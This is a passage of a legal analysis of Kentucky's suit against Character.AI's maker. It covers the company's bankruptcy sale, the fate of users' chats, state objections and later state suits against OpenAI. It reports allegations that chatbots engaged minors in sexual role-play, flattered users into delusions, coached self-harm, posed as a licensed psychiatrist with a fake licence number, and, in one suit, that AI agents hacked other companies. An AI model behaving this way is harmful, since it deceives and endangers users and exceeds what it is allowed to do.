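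The founders might try to get the stay extended to cover them. Companies often promise to cover their executives' legal costs, so the bankrupt company might have to pay a judgment against a founder. In *A.H. Robins v. Piccinin* (1986), a federal appeals court upheld this kind of extension for people connected to the maker of the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that injured many women. The court required unusual circumstances, however, such as a suit against an individual that is really a suit against the company. Kentucky can respond that it wants to hold the founders responsible for what they personally did.

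The state may have more trouble with its alternative argument that the founders and the company were really one. In *Emoral* (2014), the appeals court covering Delaware held that a claim of this general type belongs to the bankrupt company's estate, the property available to pay its creditors, if it would benefit all of them equally. If that rule applies here, only the company or a court-appointed trustee could bring or settle that claim against the founders.

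That would leave Kentucky with its better-supported argument about the founders' own conduct. But the state may also need the "alter ego" argument for jurisdiction. It could say it is using that argument only to establish jurisdiction, not to collect the company's debts, though a judge might not accept the distinction.

The company cannot use its own bankruptcy plan to wipe out the state's claims against the founders without the state's consent. In *Harrington v. Purdue Pharma* (2024), the Supreme Court rejected a plan that would have shielded the Sackler family, who owned the opioid maker Purdue, from lawsuits by people who had not agreed to it. Kentucky could still choose to release the founders in a settlement.

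### What would the buyer be responsible for?

Character Technologies wants to sell its assets "free and clear of all liens, claims, interests, and encumbrances". In an ordinary purchase, a buyer that carries on the same business can sometimes inherit the seller's legal liabilities. A bankruptcy judge can prevent that, which makes buyers willing to pay more. Creditors then have to seek payment from the sale money rather than from the buyer.

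Delaware's federal appeals court reads this protection broadly. In *Trans World Airlines* (2003), it held that American Airlines had bought TWA's assets free of discrimination claims by TWA's employees, including claims a federal agency was pursuing. Kentucky would therefore struggle to make Smirks and Pangs pay for chats from 2023 or 2025. The buyer agreed to take on certain liabilities, but the November notice specifies only overdue amounts on contracts it wants to keep, according to *Character.ai users' chats face a $10m sale to Smirks and Pangs* (Rijo, 2026).

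But the buyer has to follow the law once it runs the app. In *Ohio v. Kovacs* (1985), a case about the bankrupt operator of a polluted industrial site, the Supreme Court said that anyone in possession of the site would have to comply with Ohio's environmental laws. In a 2016 case about General Motors' faulty ignition switches, a federal appeals court in New York held that a "free and clear" order did not protect the new GM from claims about its own conduct after the sale.

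If Smirks and Pangs reopened intimate chats to 13-year-olds in January, Kentucky could sue the company for doing so, or sue earlier if the plan became known. The new owner would also be subject from its first day to the April 2026 rule on counting violations, so it would risk more from a new violation than Character Technologies did.

Kentucky doesn't have an injunction yet, so the buyer has no existing order to inherit. If Judge Shepherd issued one next year against a company that no longer owned Character.AI, it would have little practical effect. The state would probably need to add Smirks and Pangs to the lawsuit and show what that company was doing wrong, or about to do wrong. Jurisdiction should be easier to establish over the buyer than over the founders, since the buyer would be offering the app in Kentucky.

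The order approving the sale is the quickest way to bind the buyer. Judge Shannon could make the sale conditional on particular safeguards, and Smirks and Pangs would have to accept them or give up the purchase. This explains why Kentucky and other states have put so much effort into the Delaware case.

### What did the attorneys general ask for?

On 14 October, 40 attorneys general, including Kentucky's, filed a notice in the bankruptcy court. It was not a lawsuit or a formal objection. They wanted potential buyers to know about the regulatory problems in advance, and they reserved the right to object later. Bot Mutiny lists the conditions they wanted any buyer to meet:

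- check ages by something more than a self-declared birth date;
- restrict minors' open-ended chats;
- remove characters that pose as therapists, doctors or lawyers;
- provide safeguards for users in a crisis;
- run a privacy programme;
- offer advertising opt-outs that work across devices;
- train models on chats only as far as users and parents have validly agreed;
- let all users delete their data before a sale;
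- stop misleading people about safety and about whether characters are human.

The company's standard sale contract, filed on 5 November, included none of the 40 attorneys general's conditions on user data (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*). The actual agreement with Smirks and Pangs, signed on 16 November, went further against those conditions. It called for a court order moving users' chats without their further consent, and the company's privacy promises would end when the sale closed (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*).

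A week later, 42 attorneys general formally objected, and Kentucky joined them. They argued that state law barred the company from selling users' personal information, especially chats that users wrote as minors, and that the platform could not be transferred without legally required safeguards. They also pointed out that the buyer could resell the data and would not have to honour requests to delete it. The states objected separately to the Disney licence, according to *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users’ Private Chats* (Duncan, 2026).

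One complaint from the attorneys general was that the company had given bidders information about its safety failures and legal exposure that it had not shared with the states or the court. That information could be particularly useful to Kentucky, which is looking for evidence of what the company knew. The state could ask for the documents in its own lawsuit, or use a bankruptcy rule that lets creditors question a company broadly about its affairs. Judges can be reluctant to let a creditor use that rule to get around the limits on gathering evidence in another case, so asking in the lawsuit may be safer.

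On 2 December the company answered part of the objection when it announced that Smirks and Pangs would not receive the accounts of users under 18 or the associated data. It also said the buyer was "committed to maintaining the high safety and privacy standards" of the platform. The company presents the exclusion of minors' accounts as a term of the deal, which a court could enforce. The commitment to high standards doesn't mention therapist characters, training or any particular age check. It is only a general assurance unless the final contract or Judge Shannon's order makes it more specific.

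### What will happen to users' chats?

Character Technologies denies that it is selling user data to "a data buyer". It says the information has to move with the platform so that people can keep their accounts, characters and old conversations. That is a reasonable explanation for transferring an adult's chats to a company that will run the same app, but it doesn't justify letting the buyer resell them.

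Excluding minors' accounts is a significant concession, since more than 2.1 million US accounts had a declared age under 18. But the exclusion may not cover everything children wrote.

| Data | What the announcement implies | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts of users currently under 18 | They stay out of the sale. | Somebody still has to store or delete them. |
| Chats that current adults wrote as minors | They may go to the buyer. | The states want these excluded too. |
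| Chats by children who claimed to be adults | They go to the buyer unless the company identified the child. | Nobody has published the number. |
| Adults' chats | They go to the buyer. | The November contract did not restrict their use or resale. |
| The AI models | They go to the buyer. | Kentucky alleges that the company trained on children's chats. |

The second row could involve many people. The count of 2.1 million covers accounts created by 13 March 2025, and anyone who was 17 on that date has since turned 18. If the company goes by a person's current age, everything they wrote as a minor could move to the new owner.

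The bankruptcy rule on selling customers' personal information grew out of the collapse of the online toy shop Toysmart in 2000. Toysmart had promised never to share its customers' information, then tried to sell it, including information about children. The Federal Trade Commission sued, and a Disney subsidiary eventually paid to have the customer list destroyed. Under a law Congress passed in 2005, a bankrupt company whose privacy policy forbids transferring personal information can sell it only if the sale is consistent with the policy or a judge approves the sale after hearing from a consumer privacy ombudsman. To approve the sale, the judge must also find that nobody has shown it would break other laws.

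The parties could disagree about whether this rule applies. The company's policy told users that "we do not sell personal information for monetary consideration", and the states treat that as a promise not to do what it is now doing. Bot Mutiny argues that the rule covers only companies that promised not to transfer data, and that Character.AI's policy permits a transfer. Both could be right about the wording, because a policy can rule out selling data to advertisers while allowing it to pass to whoever buys the business.

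North Carolina's attorney general said the court has ordered an ombudsman, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026). The ombudsman, an independent privacy expert, will review any sale that involves accounts, chats or the platform's operations, and then advise Judge Shannon. The ombudsman can describe what users stand to lose and suggest less harmful alternatives, such as deleting old chats or asking people for consent, but cannot veto the sale.

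The states have a recent precedent in 23andMe, a genetic testing company that went bankrupt with data on about 13 million customers. Several states wanted it to get each customer's express consent before selling their genetic data, which the company called impractical. According to the American Bankruptcy Institute, some of the states then agreed not to oppose the sale in return for safeguards, including a permanent right to delete the data. The court approved the sale, which closed in July 2025. A similar compromise seems more likely here than a complete ban on moving adults' chats. The comparison is imperfect because 23andMe's founder controlled the winning bidder, while Character.AI's users know very little about Smirks and Pangs.

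In October, the company told users that they could still download their data or delete their accounts. A family that might sue should speak to a lawyer before deleting anything.

Kentucky faces a similar conflict, because it wants the company to stop keeping children's conversations without parental consent, but those conversations may be its best evidence of what the chatbots wrote and how often. After the sale, the old company would hold the minors' accounts and Smirks and Pangs would hold most of the rest. A company that is closing down has little reason to keep paying for storage. Kentucky could ask Judge Shannon to require both the old company and Smirks and Pangs to preserve the relevant records securely, give the state access to them, and delete them once the lawsuit is over.

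## Was Kentucky first, and what have other states done?

Kentucky was the first state to sue a company whose main product is a chatbot over harm to children. At least one other state had already sued over a chatbot, and families and regulators had been pursuing Character.AI for more than a year. Since January 2026, at least 13 other states have sued chatbot makers. Twelve sued OpenAI, and only Pennsylvania appears to have followed Kentucky in suing Character Technologies.

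### What exactly was Kentucky first at?

K105's *KY sues company that created Character.AI, chatbot blamed on 2 teenage suicides* reported an announcement from Coleman's office that Kentucky was the first state to sue a chatbot company for preying on children and causing them to hurt themselves. That wording presents as fact what the state still has to prove. Swift was more careful, writing that, according to the state, this was the first US regulatory suit against a chatbot company.

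The word "company" matters because Utah had already sued Snap on 30 June 2025, partly over My AI, a chatbot inside Snapchat. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah Sues Snapchat For Unleashing Experimental AI Technology On Young Users* (2025), the state alleged that Snap had not tested My AI properly and that the chatbot gave underage users harmful advice about alcohol, drugs and sex. But the chatbot was a small part of a case about addictive features, drug dealing and sexual extortion on a social media app.

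Utah's legal claims against Snap look a lot like Kentucky's. In three counts, Utah accuses Snap of unconscionable design, of deceiving the public about safety, and of violating the Utah Consumer Privacy Act. The first two match the two halves of Kentucky's Count I, and the third is close to Count III.

The most similar earlier suit in Kentucky is the one Coleman filed against the gaming platform Roblox in Madison Circuit Court in October 2025. He alleged that Roblox knowingly enabled the sexual exploitation of children and that predators used its in-game currency to lure them, according to the Maryland Coordination and Analysis Center's *Kentucky attorney general sues Roblox alleging a "playground for predators"*. He also alleged that children encountered sexual and violent games, including some that re-enacted the killing of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk.

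In both cases, Coleman accuses a company of attracting children and doing too little to protect them. On Roblox, most of the alleged danger comes from other people, such as predators and the users who build the games. That gives Roblox a more natural Section 230 defence than Character Technologies, whose own model writes the replies. But the harm is easier to explain in the Roblox case, because grooming a child is a crime when an adult does it, and a court has yet to decide how to treat a chatbot that does something similar.

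### Who was already investigating Character.AI?

Megan Garcia sued Character.AI in October 2024, and two Texas families followed on 9 December. Three days later, Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton announced an investigation of the company and 14 others under the state's privacy and children's online safety laws. In August 2025 he opened another inquiry, accusing Character.AI and Meta's AI Studio of potentially misleading children by presenting chatbots as a source of mental health support. When Texas sued a chatbot maker in October 2026, however, it sued OpenAI rather than Character.AI.

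Several other states, including Illinois, began investigating Character.AI after Garcia sued. The Illinois Attorney General says the states found potential violations of consumer protection and privacy law. States later told the bankruptcy court that they had tried to negotiate terms with the company. Kentucky got its allegations before a judge sooner by suing, but neither approach had produced a publicly reported binding order by the time the company filed for bankruptcy.

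In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including Character Technologies, OpenAI, Meta and Snap, to explain how they test and monitor companion chatbots used by children. It used its power to study an industry, which it can do without suspecting anyone of breaking the law. Such a study can lead to enforcement later but cannot itself result in a penalty.

Attorneys general also sent joint letters. Bloomberg Government lists one from August 2025, in which 44 alleged that leading companies' chatbots were having sexualised interactions with minors and encouraging drug use and violence. In December, 42 wrote to Character Technologies and others demanding safeguards against "sycophantic and delusional outputs", meaning replies that flatter users or encourage false beliefs. They warned that companies could face civil and criminal liability.

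These letters did not order any action, but they could help a state show that a company knew about a problem. They came rather late for Kentucky, since by December 2025 Character.AI had already withdrawn open-ended chat from users it identified as minors.

### What did the families' settlements decide?

On 7 January 2026, the day before Kentucky sued, news broke that Character.AI and Google had agreed to settle with the families. The agreements covered Garcia's case in Florida and lawsuits by families in Texas, Colorado and New York, including the one by Juliana Peralta's parents. The parties did not publish the terms, so outsiders don't know how much the companies paid, how they divided the cost, or whether Character.AI promised to change anything.

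The settlements don't bind Kentucky because it did not sign them. A parent who settles her own claim over her child's death can't give up the state's power to enforce its consumer law.

Kentucky can't treat the settlements as an admission either. Companies settle for many reasons, including to avoid the cost of a trial, and courts generally don't let a plaintiff use a settlement to prove the defendant was at fault.

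The state may still want the evidence the families' lawyers gathered. If that includes internal emails or training records, Kentucky could request them from the company or subpoena them. A confidentiality clause in a private settlement usually doesn't block a court's demand for evidence, though a judge might limit who can see it.

### Which states have sued since?

| Date | State | Defendant | Legal basis | Founders or executives sued | Status |
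|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 January 2026 | Kentucky | Character Technologies | Consumer protection and privacy laws; unjust enrichment | Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas | No reported ruling; company bankrupt |
| 1 May 2026 | Pennsylvania | Character Technologies | Medical Practice Act | None reported | No reported ruling; company bankrupt |
| June 2026 | Florida | OpenAI | Consumer protection law, including children's privacy | Sam Altman | Back in state court since September |
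| 14 October 2026 | Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia (separate suits) | OpenAI | Each state's consumer protection law | None reported | No reported ruling |
| 23 October 2026 | Texas | OpenAI | Deceptive Trade Practices Act; children's online safety law | Sam Altman | No reported ruling |
| Mid-November 2026 | California | OpenAI | Deceptive safety claims; public nuisance | None reported | No reported ruling |
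| 17 November 2026 | Oregon | OpenAI | Unlawful Trade Practices Act | None reported | No reported ruling |

**Pennsylvania** brought a much narrower case than Kentucky. It concerns a user-created character called "Emilie", which allegedly offered psychiatric assessments and claimed seven years' experience as a psychiatrist, according to the law firm Dechert. The state says the character also gave a fake Pennsylvania licence number. The governor's office said in *Shapiro Administration Sues Character.AI* that it wanted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order a court can issue before trial.

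Pennsylvania has to persuade the court that a chatbot can practise medicine unlawfully and that Character Technologies is responsible when one does. It doesn't need to prove that a child was hurt or that the company's marketing misled anybody. The company can point to its disclaimers, which it strengthened in December 2024 for characters with titles such as "doctor", but a disclaimer is less convincing when the character answers a direct question by inventing a licence. The order Pennsylvania wants would be fairly easy to write, since engineers can test whether characters claim to hold a licence.

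The eight states that sued OpenAI on 14 October filed separately but worked together. Bernard and Hendrix found in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026) that the states shared lawyers and that large passages of their complaints were identical. The states allege that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable in order to win users' trust, and that the chatbot then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and coached people to hurt themselves or others.

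They also make claims that go far beyond child safety, accusing OpenAI of releasing AI agents that hacked other companies. They want courts to stop the company from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure those models are aligned with human values. Kentucky asks for nothing like this. A judge would probably find such an order much harder to supervise than an age-check requirement, because researchers don't agree on how to measure alignment.

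**Texas** brought one claim against OpenAI under its general consumer law and another under the SCOPE Act, a state law on children's online safety, according to Bot Mutiny's *Texas Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over ChatGPT* (2026). WBAP's *Paxton Sues OpenAI And Sam Altman Over Suicide Claims, Seeks ChatGPT Ban* (2026) reported that the state wants a ban on ChatGPT for minors, independent safety reviews and $10,000 per violation. That is five times Kentucky's maximum penalty. Klibanoff's *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI* (2026) noted that Paxton was running for the U.S. Senate with financial backing from Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's main competitors. This is a reason to read his press releases sceptically, but it doesn't affect whether OpenAI broke Texas law.

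**California** accused OpenAI of making deceptive safety claims and creating a public nuisance, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026). Public nuisance is an old legal claim against conduct that interferes with a community's health or safety. States have used it against opioid companies, but Kentucky did not bring it against Character.AI.

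**Oregon** wants at least $2.035 billion. The money may be a penalty, although OPB's *Oregon AG sues OpenAI, claims company knowingly endangers teens* (2026) described it as compensation for Oregonians. Oregon law allows up to $25,000 for each willful violation, and $2.035 billion is exactly 81,400 times that amount. At Kentucky's $2,000 maximum, the same number of violations would come to about $163 million.

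### Did the other states copy Kentucky?

Most of the later suits make the same basic claim as Kentucky's, that a company broke general consumer law by telling the public a dangerous chatbot was safe. Oregon's case against OpenAI is especially similar. Oregon's attorney general, Dan Rayfield, told OPB that no specific incident in the state had led him to sue, and Coleman's complaint does not identify a child in Kentucky. Oregon also says that children can easily bypass OpenAI's safeguards and that its parental tools failed to alert parents to conversations about suicide and self-harm. Kentucky makes much the same complaint about Character.AI's Parental Insights.

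But there is little evidence that the other states took the idea from Kentucky. The article that called Kentucky's complaint a blueprint came out in May 2026, before any state had sued OpenAI, so the claim was a prediction. Defence lawyers at the firm O'Melveny wrote the article, and they have a business interest in warning companies about new lawsuits.

The social media cases are a more likely source for the October suits. Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) described New Mexico's case against Meta as their template. The jury in that case imposed $375 million in penalties, and in August a judge ordered another $567 million in relief. The same month, Meta agreed to a settlement with nearly every state that could cost it up to $18 billion. Kentucky's private lawyers, Motley Rice, had played a leading role in the opioid and social media litigation,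 so Kentucky and the later states probably drew on the same experience.

The states differ more on whom to sue and on privacy. Kentucky named Shazeer and De Freitas as defendants, while Florida and Texas named Altman, who, unlike them, still runs his company. Three of Kentucky's five counts concern data, and Florida also raised children's privacy, but safety and deception seem to be the main issues for most of the other states.

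OpenAI also has an argument that Character Technologies lacks, because it says that nearly nine in ten teenagers who use ChatGPT use it for learning, information, skill-building or productivity, and that teenagers spend under 15 minutes a day on it on average (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). If a court weighs a product's harms against its benefits, it will probably give more weight to homework help than to role-play.

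Laura Zimmerman of Common Sense Media questioned whether OpenAI knows which of its users are teenagers, according to AsiaOne's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026). If it doesn't, those averages may leave out many children who lied about their age.

The cases could still affect one another. Every judge hearing one would be interested in a ruling on whether chatbot replies are protected speech, although a decision by a court in Oregon or Texas would not bind a court in Kentucky. OpenAI can also afford to fight for years, so the first important decisions may come from its cases rather than Kentucky's.

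### What do chatbot laws require?

While attorneys general were suing under existing laws, California and New York passed new laws on companion chatbots in 2025. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbot Developers Brace for Impending Wave of State Regulation* (2026) explains that both laws define these chatbots by their ability to simulate a continuing human relationship and require companies to adopt safety protocols and tell users they are talking to a machine.

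New York's law requires a company to look for signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and refer the user to crisis services. It must also remind users that they are not talking to a human, at the start and at least every three hours during a long conversation. The state's attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day for violations.

California adds rules for users the company knows are minors. The chatbot must remind them every three hours to take a break, and the company must take reasonable steps to stop it from producing sexually explicit images or telling the minor to engage in sexual conduct. People injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

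Character.AI's notice, timer and suicide-prevention pop-up from October 2024 might have satisfied much of this if the pop-up had worked reliably. California's original wording also seems not to cover some of the conduct Kentucky complains about. It may not apply to a character that engages a 13-year-old in written sexual role-play without producing an image or telling the child to do anything. A rule that covers only known minors also does little to protect a child who enters a false birth date.

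Nevada and Utah regulated chatbots used for mental health. Nevada's law bars companies from claiming that their AI can provide professional mental health care. Pennsylvania is trying to solve the same problem with a law written for human doctors.

In February 2026 the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, was tracking about 70 chatbot bills. More than 70 advocacy groups backed a model bill that would treat chatbots as products, set standards for liability and let attorneys general write safety rules. Legislators in Arizona and Vermont introduced versions of it. A U.S. Senate bill from October 2025 would ban AI companions for minors.

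Kentucky's most relevant new law from 2026, an April change to how courts count violations of the Consumer Protection Act, made it riskier to deceive parents. It doesn't mention chatbots or specify what kind of age check a chatbot company must use or when it must alert a parent.

### Should states enforce old laws or write new ones?

The main argument for suing now is that a company shouldn't tell parents something false about safety, whether or not a chatbot statute exists. Kentucky's Act dates from 1972 and applies to a misleading app for the same reason it applies to a misleading college website. It also covers conduct from before 2026, which a new law usually can't. An attorney general's investigation can also uncover facts that legislators need. Kentucky's restored passages, for example, include user complaints that the public had never seen.

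Waiting would also give companies more influence over the result. In early 2026, OpenAI and Common Sense Media jointly backed a California ballot measure on children's use of chatbots, which critics saw as a way to avoid stricter rules. By October, Common Sense Media was urging OpenAI to restrict ChatGPT to adults until it could offer teenagers a safe product.

However, companies have a fair objection to being sued under general laws. An engineer can't tell from the word "unconscionable" whether an age check that misses 5% of children is good enough. Thirteen or more courts could give different answers, and a company might learn the standard only after violating it.

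Lawsuits also apply only to the companies that are sued. Meta's settlement didn't bind its competitors, and an OpenAI spokesman said the company wanted policies that apply to "the entire AI industry — not just one company." That position is convenient for a defendant but reasonable, because if a court forced only one chatbot maker to turn children away, many children would switch to another.

Character.AI's bankruptcy strengthens the case for specific rules. An injunction against the old company might now have little effect on the app, but a statute requiring proper age checks would apply to the new owner without a trial or a special condition in the sale.

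Whether a state should sue or legislate depends on the claim. States have little reason to delay a deception case, because a new statute would add almost nothing to the existing ban on misleading people. Legislation is better suited to age checks, crisis alerts and limits on open-ended chat, because these involve trade-offs among safety, privacy and free speech, and a legislature can set one standard for every company. But it would have to write that standard more carefully than California did, or a company could comply while children kept having the conversations Kentucky describes.
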